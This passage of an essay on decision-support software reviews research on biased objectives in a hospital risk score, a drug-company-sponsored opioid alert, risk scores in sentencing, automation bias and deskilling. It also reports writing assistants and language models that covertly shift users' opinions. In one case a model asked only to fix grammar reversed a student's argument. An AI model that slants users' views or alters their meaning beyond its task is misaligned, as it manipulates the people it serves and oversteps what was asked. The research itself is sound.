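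That simulation used patients' actual health, which no software could know in advance. A more realistic test was to train new versions that differed only in what they predicted:

| What the software predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
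| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each version was best at finding what it had learned to predict. The manufacturer used its own data on 3.7 million patients to confirm the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. They changed only the objective and kept the same patients, inputs and training process.

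People were involved in this system throughout. When a patient's score was in roughly the top half, the software asked the patient's own doctor to consider enrolling them. Of the patients who ended up in the programme, 19.2% were Black, barely more than the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. Choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the figure to 26.9%. The doctors corrected very little of the bias, perhaps because no individual case looked wrong. Dantzig could detect his program's error by tasting the brine, but a doctor who sees a sick patient on a list has no reason to think about the equally sick patient who isn't on it. The researchers found the problem only by comparing scores with health records for tens of thousands of people.

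Software can help with such comparisons. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method that could identify the least biased of these three targets from the records of 1,024 patients. Somebody still had to suggest the targets and decide to compare patients by race.

### Could AI work out the objective itself?

If people are bad at stating objectives, perhaps AI shouldn't rely on them to do it. It could infer which objective would explain their behaviour, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. It could also talk to people until it understood what they wanted. Developers already train chatbots partly on people's choices between pairs of answers.

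A language model would have spared Dantzig most of his trouble. His doctor assumed that everyone knows not to eat too much salt, and today's models have picked this up from the enormous amount of human writing they were trained on. A model could also have prompted him to say which foods he found filling. AI is much better than a linear program at handling requirements that nearly everyone shares and nobody bothers to state.

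It is harder to infer what a particular person wants from what she does. Health spending is a record of behaviour, and the hospital's software went wrong by relying on it. An AI that used those records to infer how much care people wanted would conclude that Black patients wanted less, even if some of them couldn't get to the clinic. The casino gamblers pose a different problem because their choices and their prices imply different preferences. With more data, we could measure both tendencies more precisely, but we still wouldn't know which one the AI should follow.

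Conversation helps only with what comes up. The volunteers in the 2026 Oxford study left out symptoms that were written down in front of them. People probably leave out purposes at least as often, since they rarely have a written list of those. A conversation can also change the preferences it is supposed to discover. Slovic describes the philosopher MacLean's argument that doctors who explain the options and then ask for a decision help construct the patient's preference. MacLean wanted them to do this consciously and without dominating the patient. An AI that interviews people about their goals is in the same position. An easy precaution would be to ask again a few days later, in a different form, and show the user where her answers conflict.

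When the objective is uncertain, a system like Bengio's Scientist AI might also be able to consider several possible objectives and show the user where they lead to different plans. In the hospital's case, managers would have seen three lists of patients before they chose a target. This would have helped them a great deal, but they would still have had to choose. All three targets were defensible, and the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was nearly twice as high under one as under another. The managers could not have learned from past behaviour which patients the programme ought to help, because that behaviour reflected the unequal access to care that had caused the problem.

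## Do the purposes served remain the user's own?

The makers of the hospital's software acted in good faith when they chose a poor proxy for health, and they helped replace it once researchers showed them the problem. Other suppliers have purposes that conflict with the user's. A doctor using their software can ask a sensible question, read the answer and make the final decision herself, yet still serve somebody else's purposes.

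### An alert that a drug company paid for

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, made software for keeping medical records. According to Prictor (2022) in *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions*, clinics got the software free and the company made its money from advertising to doctors. The software also included clinical decision support alerts, which appeared during a patient's visit and suggested what the doctor might do.

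According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Both companies expected it to make doctors prescribe more extended-release opioids, and Practice Fusion promoted it as a good return on investment. Prictor identifies the opioid maker as Purdue Pharma and explains that the alert ignored the clinical guidelines for chronic pain. It listed opioids as equal alternatives to exercise, cognitive behavioural therapy and milder painkillers, which had evidence behind them.

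The doctor could choose anything on the list or ignore it. The alert appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and 2019 and produced tens of thousands of extra opioid prescriptions, fewer than one for every 2,000 alerts. A doctor looking back over a month's work would therefore probably have noticed nothing. The effect was visible only in the total number of prescriptions, which Purdue had paid to increase.

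In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. Over $26 million of that was a criminal fine and forfeiture, and the company admitted taking kickbacks from the opioid maker. The rest settled civil claims, including unproven claims about thirteen similar deals with drug companies. The Justice Department alleges that Practice Fusion let drug companies choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when it would appear and, in some cases, draft its wording.

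The department also says that the sponsored alerts "did not always reflect accepted medical standards", which suggests that some of them did. Suppose a company pays for a medically correct reminder to test for a disease that its drug treats. The doctor sees this reminder because the company paid for it, and doesn't see an equally sound one about exercise that had no sponsor. A reviewer who checked each alert against the evidence would have caught the pain alert but approved this one.

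It is hard to say how common such deals are. *Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US* counted six vendors that had settled with the Justice Department, and only one of the cases involved steering prescriptions. But outsiders would seldom discover one. Prictor says it is unclear how the prescription-steering deal came to light, and sees no reason to think it was an isolated incident.

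A supplier can also bias a tool without being paid to, and perhaps without meaning to. The social network X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which the language model Grok adds context to other people's posts. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave Grok posts about abortion, following X's published implementation. Grok's context agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice ones, and they traced the difference to a single guideline in X's instructions to the model. A reader who clicks the button only wants to understand a post, and has no way of knowing that this guideline affects which side gets support.

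### What a risk score does to a decision

Sometimes the user's own priorities change. A judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial has to weigh the crime he might commit against the harm of jailing someone whom no court has convicted. In a very simplified form, she should detain him if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that he commits a crime, H is how bad she thinks that crime would be, and C is how bad she thinks it would be to jail him. If she considers the crime twice as bad as the jailing, she should detain anyone whose risk is above 50%.

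A risk score is supposed to improve her estimate of p. H and C are matters of value, and the software has no information about them. But seeing the score may also make risk seem more important to her, so that she begins to detain people when p is 40%. She would then predict better but follow a stricter policy that nobody had chosen.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen found this kind of shift in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021). They had members of the public make simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans, with and without an algorithm's risk assessment. Seeing the assessment changed how people weighed risk against other considerations. They became more sensitive to differences in risk when deciding on release, and more cautious about lending when deciding on loans. A government that introduced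 risk assessments only to get better predictions could end up lending less, without any official having argued for it.

The participants were not judges or loan officers, and someone with years of experience may have firmer priorities. The result also doesn't show that people's original priorities were better, since they may have been paying too little attention to risk before they saw the scores.

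### Writing with a slanted assistant

Researchers have studied changes in users' opinions most closely with AI that helps people write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About two-thirds had an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest continuations arguing for one side.

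People whose writing assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good for society, and an assistant that opposed social media had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35% of the control group. Few people noticed the slant, and only 10% of those who already agreed with their assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Haste explains part of the effect on what people wrote, because the fastest writers were swayed most, but people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences were still swayed.

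*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 people in all. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those given AI suggestions favouring the tests ended up nearly half a point closer on a five-point scale to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions shifted.

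In the other experiment, 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. Participants who wrote with an assistant had since moved towards its side, while the control group had not. Most participants called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them. Warning some people about the bias beforehand and telling others immediately afterwards did not reduce the shift.

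In these experiments, the researchers deliberately built in the bias and measured opinions soon after the writing. Nobody has yet tested whether the shifts fade, as the changed preferences in Dan Simon's experiments did, or build up in someone who uses the same assistant every day.

People don't notice partly because they feel in charge of the text. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while they watched a replay of their own writing session of this kind. The suggestions appeared a second or two after participants stopped typing, often before they had worked out their next point. They then stopped thinking of ideas and started judging whether they agreed with the one on the screen. One participant had planned to write mostly about the good side of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and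 harassment because, "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong!"

Another participant felt no pressure because it was always possible to take a suggestion back. It was, but people only take back what they disagree with, and they have little reason to disagree with a true sentence about a real problem. Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that seeing suggestions about a topic strongly predicted that a person would write about it, even after accounting for text the person had accepted directly.

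People could try to avoid this by writing a draft themselves and asking the AI only to edit it. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested this with 86 essays that university students had written about self-driving cars in 2021. The students' own revisions changed the meaning a little, in various directions, while revisions by three language models changed it more, generally towards support for self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons. A model that was supposed to correct only the grammar changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The student would probably have caught this on a careful reading, but people who ask for a grammar check may not reread the argument.

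Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 who could use a language model, about half let it write much of the essay. The share of essays that stayed neutral was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people without AI. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with them as the control group was with theirs. Participants chose how heavily to use the model, so those without a strong opinion may have been more likely to hand over the writing, in which case they lost less than the figures suggest.

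A small tilt in each text could matter more when a whole network uses the same tool. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to write or improve posts on contested topics while preserving the author's voice and meaning, and still found consistent slants, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. To see how such slants might spread, they adapted a standard model in which each person's opinion is a weighted average of the opinion she started with and the opinions she reads. The AI changes every opinion x, on a scale from 0 to 1, into

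mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the opinion that the AI leaves as it is, and a smaller m means a stronger pull towards it.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.50, ν is 0.80 and m is 0.9. A single edit moves a post from 0.50 to 0.53. If people give 20% weight to their starting opinion and 80% to what they read, their opinions settle at about 0.59, because the AI keeps tilting posts by people whom earlier posts have already moved. If they weight the two equally, their opinions settle at about 0.53, the same as after a single edit. The danger therefore depends on how easily people sway each other and how many of them use the tool.

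### Judges who were lenient with the young

Users don't always follow a tool's recommendations, even when it has official backing. In 2002 Virginia introduced statewide risk scores for felony sentencing, which predicted whether a defendant would reoffend and came with a sentencing recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores changed judges' sentencing, but that judges systematically departed from the recommendations. An earlier version of the paper reports that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but were consistently lenient with young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

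The scores produced no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in imprisonment. Stevenson and Doleac read this pattern as "suggestive of alternative objectives", not as the waste of a useful tool that it would be if the only purpose of sentencing were to prevent crime.

The same inequality shows how a judge's departure from the tool's recommendation can be a mistake by the tool's measure but sound by her own. Take two burglars, aged 45 and 20, and suppose the judge thinks imprisoning the older one is justified if his risk of reoffending is above 40%. She may think the younger one is less to blame because he is immature, and that prison would do more damage to the rest of his life. Both beliefs raise C, so she sets his threshold at 60%. If his risk is 50%, a tool that applies the 40% threshold to everyone recommends prison, but she gives him probation.

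Half of the young men she treats this way will offend again. Anyone who grades her by reoffending will count those cases as errors, although she knew the odds and accepted them. The conflict is especially strong with young men because their youth raises the risk of reoffending and also strengthens the case for mercy, but the score includes only the risk.

Other tools similarly leave out their users' purposes. Nystrom (2020), in *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*, points out that software can work only with priorities that someone has expressed as words, numbers or categories. He advises hospitals to check whether the purpose behind a tool, such as saving money, matches what patients and staff care about. When users often override a tool in the same kind of case, their overrides may be the best available evidence of a purpose the designers left out.

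However, the judges may also have been wrong about the facts. A judge who thinks young burglars rarely reoffend has a bad estimate of p, and the score should correct it. Researchers can't tell her from a judge who knows the risk and is lenient anyway by looking at sentencing records alone. They would have to tell each judge the true reoffending rate and see whether her sentences changed.

The judges also did not keep their own priorities entirely. According to the Washington Informer, Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants under 23 were four percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison after the scores were introduced, and that their sentences were 12% longer than those of older defendants. The judges seem to have protected young people from only part of the recommendations' effect.

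Some of the judges may not have known what went into the risk score. *Breaking open the "black box"* (Prison Policy Initiative, 2018) cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges said they were "very familiar" with the tool, while 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. A judge who doesn't know that youth raises the score may see "high risk" and assume it reflects a long criminal record. She would then punish a young man more harshly because of his age, even though she believes that youth is a reason for leniency.

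### Telling learning from displacement

Good advice should sometimes change what a person wants. A patient who wants to live as long as possible may learn what the last months of a treatment are like and decide that she would rather be comfortable at home. She has learned something about her own aims. If a doctor led her to the same decision by describing only the side effects, he would have replaced her aim with his, even if everything he told her was true.

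One way to tell the difference is to ask what would have happened if the tool had favoured the other side. In the 2023 experiment, people were assigned an assistant at random and moved towards whichever side it took. Many of them would presumably have moved the other way with the other assistant, so the merits of the question can't have decided the direction. They may still have learned something, because there are good arguments on both sides and a person who hears only one side's will reasonably move towards it.

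Williams-Ceci and colleagues had some participants read the assistant's arguments as a list and then write without autocomplete. Their opinions shifted less than those of people who wrote with the suggestions, so new information can't explain the whole effect. The researchers don't know what explains the rest. People may have inferred their opinions from what they had just written, or the assistant's side may have come to mind more easily.

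Another test is to tell the person what caused the change and see whether she still stands by it. Practice Fusion clearly fails this test, since a doctor who learned that Purdue's marketers had helped write the pain alert would surely stop trusting it. But in the writing experiment, people's opinions shifted just as much when they knew about the bias, and a person whose opinion has shifted will judge the change by her new opinion. Her approval would count for more if she gave it a few weeks later, after hearing the best case for the other side.

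Measures of accuracy can't replace these tests. Two judges with perfect predictions of reoffending but different thresholds would sentence the same burglar differently, and records of who reoffended couldn't show which threshold was right. Likewise, fact-checkers could confirm every sentence from the assistant that brought up fake news and harassment, but they would have no correct answer for how much of an essay on social media should be about harassment.

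A tool can therefore score well on accuracy while it shifts its users' priorities. Detecting the shift requires comparing people who use the tool with people who don't, or with people who use a tool that leans the other way. An individual user can't make this comparison because she never learns what she would have thought without the tool. The supplier usually has the data to make it, but in Practice Fusion's case the supplier was selling the influence.

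## Do people notice when the tool is wrong?

A slanted tool can change what its user wants without displaying anything false. A wrong diagnosis or a missed warning should be easier to catch, because the user can check it against the patient or the instruments. Karnofsky's case for tool AI relied on such checks. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested how often people notice a tool's mistakes, mostly by planting errors in software and counting how many go unnoticed.

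Many people do, but others show automation bias, which can lead them to follow a tool's wrong advice or to assume that all is well when it gives no warning. Researchers call the first mistake a commission error and the second an omission error. A doctor makes a commission error if she prescribes a tenfold overdose because her software suggested it. She might make an omission error if the software has no record that two drugs interact and she prescribes both without looking them up.

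### Missed gauges in a simulated cockpit

The best-known experiment is in Linda Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s. Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, had 80 students each fly eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. The students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their plane passed certain points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right.

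Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave correct advice on 88, failed to announce six and recommended the wrong response to another six. The table shows how many events the average student handled correctly. The third row isn't in the report, but it follows from the other figures.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
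| 6 events where the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong recommendations, and students followed them 65% of the time, although the instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Only one student followed none of the six, and almost a quarter followed them all.

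Yet students with the aid did better overall, because it was right so often. On these figures, it would have had to fail on about one event in five to lose that advantage, assuming students relied on it just as much. An airline that counted total errors would keep the aid. That would be the right decision unless the rare failures were also the dangerous ones, and a count of errors doesn't measure how dangerous each one is.

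Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the researchers programmed the display to show a false engine fire warning. They had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

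Some people may not realise that they have followed the software without checking it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation Bias* that when pilots described how they had reached a decision, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. If so, an organisation can't find out whether its staff check the software just by asking them.

### Why people stop checking

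Researchers have suggested that people may miss a tool's errors because they want to save effort, trust the tool too much, have too much else to attend to, or feel that the tool has taken over part of the responsibility. These explanations overlap, and the experiments support some better than others.

Saving effort is the best-supported explanation, though most of the evidence is indirect. Skitka wanted to know whether people who make commission errors look at the other instruments and discount them, or never look. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engine plane when they hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports a fire in the first engine, while the gauges indicate that the second is failing. She told the students how reliable each source was, varied the figures, and asked them 18 times which engine they would shut down. On average they showed no preference for the computer,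 and they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable.

When people had both pieces of information in front of them and checking took no effort, the bias disappeared. In the simulated flights, they had to look away from the moving target to read a gauge. Skitka concluded that people make these errors because they don't check, not because they trust the computer more than the gauges. Her written scenario had no time pressure and included exact information about how reliable everything was, so it can't show how a pilot would weigh a gauge that contradicted the computer in a real emergency.

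The evidence on trust is less clear. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate committed more errors of both kinds, but they were right that it raised accuracy in general. Skitka writes that students who rated the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but her correlations, as labelled, imply the opposite. Overall, the students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. They still followed most of its bad recommendations, so a general warning that a tool is unreliable may not change much.

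People may also defer to advice in general rather than to machines in particular. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three studies by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in which people made decisions about teachers with the help of a numerical prediction. In all three, participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a human expert. Civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm.

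Divided attention can't fully explain why people miss the tool's errors. Skitka's two groups had the same joystick, map and gauges, yet the group without the aid missed far fewer of the six events that the aid failed to announce. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had people prescribe medicines with software that was sometimes wrong. Between 52% and 66% of them made commission errors, depending on the version of the task, but neither a more complex task nor an interruption made a difference to the bias.

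The students who made the most errors in Skitka's experiment tended to agree that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility". This was the strongest association she found, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors. But students answered the question after the flights, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they did. Mosier and Skitka's group also tried to make pilots feel more responsible by holding them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, although they may just have been more careful.

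A second person may not help much either if responsibility spreads across the team. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students flew alone and 48 pairs flew together, with both members responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs made as many errors as the individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation didn't help, and neither did telling people during training that they must verify. People taught specifically about automation bias made 2.6 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.8 for those given the usual training, but they made no fewer omission errors.

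This difference makes sense, because a wrong recommendation at least gives the user something to check. When the tool fails to flag an event, nothing on the screen prompts her to look, so she can be sure of catching the failure only by monitoring everything all the time. The tool would then save her very little work.

### Wrong advice in the clinic

Software that advises doctors usually handles one case at a time, so doctors have longer to think than Skitka's students did. Kate Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), includes a version of the systematic review she published that year with Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt. She measured the harm from bad advice in two ways.

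The first compares people who received wrong advice with people who received none. In the studies that Goddard combined, people with wrong advice decided incorrectly in 54% of cases, compared with 42% for people without advice. Her meta-analysis estimated that wrong advice increased the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. The cases were difficult, and unaided clinicians were often wrong too.

The second measure is how often people have the right answer, see wrong advice and switch to a wrong answer. This happened in 6% to 11% of cases in the four papers that reported it. These losses are fairly small, and in the trial of ILIAD and QMR, which had a result of 6%, the gains were twice as large.

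Goddard warned that the evidence was limited. Few researchers had set out to study the effects of wrong advice, and most of the figures came from studies with other aims. Researchers also seldom reported how often the software was right. Without that, a reader can't tell whether 6% means clinicians resisted a lot of bad advice or accepted most of a small amount.

People also miss errors outside the laboratory. Electrocardiogram machines print an interpretation of the heart's rhythm, and sometimes wrongly report atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that doctors often treat with blood thinners. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of these incorrect readings, even though they had the tracing in front of them and could have read it. In 10% of cases, patients received drugs they didn't need.

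### A trial with ChatGPT

Language models' answers come with fluent explanations, which may make a wrong answer more convincing than a bare recommendation. Training in how these models fail might make doctors more careful. In a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors with such training respond to errors (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025).

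The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For 22 of them, the researchers left the recommendations unchanged. For the other 22, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes the errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

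The scores reflected reasoning as well as the final answer. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify* (2025), physicians had to give three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their top choice and up to three next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
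|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% confidence interval −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These scores are averages over all six cases, including the three in which both groups had the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the unadjusted gap in reasoning scores on the altered cases was about 23 points. It would be larger among those who read the advice, because about 30% of the physicians didn't consult ChatGPT.

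The trial can't show whether the wrong advice made these doctors worse than they would have been alone, because nobody worked without ChatGPT. Suppose unaided physicians would have scored 75% on the altered cases. Then good advice would have raised the score to 85% in one group, and bad advice would have lowered it to 62% in the other. But if unaided physicians would have scored 62%, the bad advice did no harm, and the whole gap came from the good advice that the second group missed. The real answer is probably in between, but the two extremes have very different implications for a hospital.

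The trial was also small, and its cases were fictitious. A doctor treating a real patient can examine them again and often sees whether the treatment works. Half of the cases had planted errors, far more than a hospital would accept from a product, and people may react differently to rare errors. They could be less suspicious because most answers turn out to be right, but they could still do less damage overall because there would be fewer errors to follow.

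Still, these physicians had recently practised evaluating AI output, had other sources to hand and were free not to use the model. If 20 hours of training had made them reliable at catching the model's errors, the two groups should have scored about the same. Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, has since tested an additional safeguard.

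### Ignoring good advice

The same profession has the opposite problem with drug alerts. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Goddard noted that medical researchers had studied this kind of disuse far more than over-reliance.

A high override rate doesn't by itself show that doctors are careless, because many alerts concern an interaction the doctor already knows about or a risk she has decided is worth taking. But *Barriers and facilitators to the adoption of electronic clinical decision support systems* (2021), a study of general practitioners, warns that too many unhelpful alerts can lead doctors to ignore important advice. It found that GPs were more willing to use a system if it did not add to the number of alerts.

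People also abandon algorithms they see make mistakes. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in which participants could earn money from accurate forecasts and had to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, often their own. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than the human. Participants lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. Dietvorst and his colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

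The magazine Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic found such aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians, so it is hard to describe doctors as simply too trusting. Davis and Kottemann's factory managers similarly undervalued their decision rule.

### How the same people do both

A doctor can easily show both over-reliance and disuse on the same morning, although they look like opposite character traits. Suppose she writes 1,000 prescriptions, of which 20 are dangerous. Her software flags 16 of the dangerous ones and 184 harmless ones, so only 8% of its 200 alerts matter. She gets used to dismissing alerts and overrides 180. If she is so rushed that she picks the 20 she heeds no better than at random, she catches one or two of the dangerous prescriptions.

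Four more dangerous prescriptions are among the 800 that the software didn't flag. She doesn't check those either, because the software usually warns her when something is wrong. Both habits are understandable, since 92% of alerts are false alarms and 99.5% of unflagged prescriptions are safe. Together they let through about 18 of the 20 dangerous prescriptions. Most doctors surely choose which alerts to heed better than this, but the example shows that she can have both habits without any consistent attitude to the software, just by reacting to how often each signal has been right.

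The timing of the advice probably also matters. A drug alert usually appears after the doctor has chosen a drug, so she has to admit a mistake to accept it. A diagnostic suggestion may appear before she has an opinion to defend, like the early list that helped GPs in the trial with simulated patients. Doctors may therefore be more likely to follow early advice, which would make it more dangerous when it is wrong.

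People also learn only from the errors they discover. A doctor who gets a warning about a drug the patient has taken safely for years can tell that it is a false alarm, and trusts the software less the next time. But the doctor may never discover that a plausible diagnosis was wrong, particularly if the patient gets better anyway or goes to another hospital. Users could therefore stop trusting a tool that makes obvious but harmless mistakes and keep relying on one that makes serious but convincing ones. Dietvorst's participants could react to the model's errors because they saw every forecast scored against the right answer, but doctors using a fluent language model often do not get that feedback.

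This makes advice like "trust it less" or "trust it more" fairly useless. If Skitka's students had been suspicious of every recommendation, they would have avoided six bad ones but lost some of the benefit on the other 88 events. Users need to be suspicious specifically when the tool is wrong, and they usually need some knowledge of the subject to recognise those cases.

### When the skill of checking fades

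That knowledge may decline when people work with a tool every day. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas in the video. Doctors measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

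*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for colonoscopy. After introducing it, the centres used the software for some colonoscopies and not others, depending on the date of the examination. The study covered 1,443 patients who had colonoscopies without AI, and compared those examined in the three months before the software arrived with those examined in the three months after.

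HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports that after doctors had been exposed to AI, their adenoma detection rate without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That is 6 fewer patients with an adenoma found for every 100 examined (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

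The centres used dates to decide who had AI, so doctors could not have given the harder patients to the software. But the study compares two periods and has no group of similar centres that went without AI. A heavier workload in the second period or an unmeasured difference between the patients could explain some or all of the fall in detection. Budzyń and colleagues say only that exposure to AI "might reduce" detection. Medical Economics calls deskilling "a pattern already documented" among these doctors, which is too strong for one observational study. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) discussed the study in the same journal's correspondence that December.

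If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, and moved their eyes around the screen less when it was off. They could instead have forgotten what an adenoma looks like, though three months seems a short time for that. The detection rate would fall in either case. A researcher could separate the two by showing doctors still pictures with one area circled and asking whether it is an adenoma. If they did as well as before, the problem would be where they looked. Patients would be no better off either way, but a habit of looking is probably quicker to restore than lost knowledge.

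A separate experiment with mammograms, by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, suggests why a doctor's own ability matters so much when the tool fails. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up confidence. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists classified correctly:

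| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. A hospital that looked only at those results would see no reason to pay for experience. The most experienced group did much better than the others only when the suggestions were wrong, and even they then gave the wrong answer more than half the time. The researchers invented the suggestions and made 30% of them wrong, so the percentages can't be used to predict what happens with a real product. Experience also doesn't always protect people. Kathleen Mosier's group found that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors.

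The effect of lost skill on checking is easy to put into numbers. If a tool is wrong in a fraction e of cases, and its user catches a fraction d of those errors, then the fraction of all cases in which an error gets through is

e × (1 − d)

Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and doctors catch 60% of its errors, so errors get through in 4% of cases. The developer then halves the tool's error rate to 5%, but after years of relying on it, the doctors catch only 20% of its errors. Errors still get through in 4% of cases, so patients have gained nothing from the improvement. If the error rate had fallen to 1%, patients would have gained a lot even if the doctors caught nothing. Lost skill is therefore most worrying while a tool is good enough for people to rely on it but still wrong often enough to need checking.

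A person may also be a weaker check on a tool if they learned the job from it. A doctor who learned to read scans from textbooks and older colleagues will make different mistakes from the software, so she can notice some of its errors. A doctor who learned mainly by seeing which areas the software marked may have learned to miss the same things it does. She could be confident and well practised and still agree with the software when it is wrong.

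The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas before the AI arrived, so there was an earlier detection rate to compare with. A doctor who trains with the software from her first day may never develop the skill, and a before-and-after study could not detect this because she would have no detection rate from before she used the AI.

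## Why did decision support so often become decision automation?

A hospital may reasonably question paying doctors to check a tool's answers if they have largely stopped catching its mistakes. Other organisations have faced the same question, and many moved to decision automation, in which software makes and carries out the decision and people handle exceptions at most. Gorry and Scott Morton expected this for routine decisions such as reordering stock, while the writer Gwern Branwen expects it nearly everywhere.

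### Why tools might turn into agents

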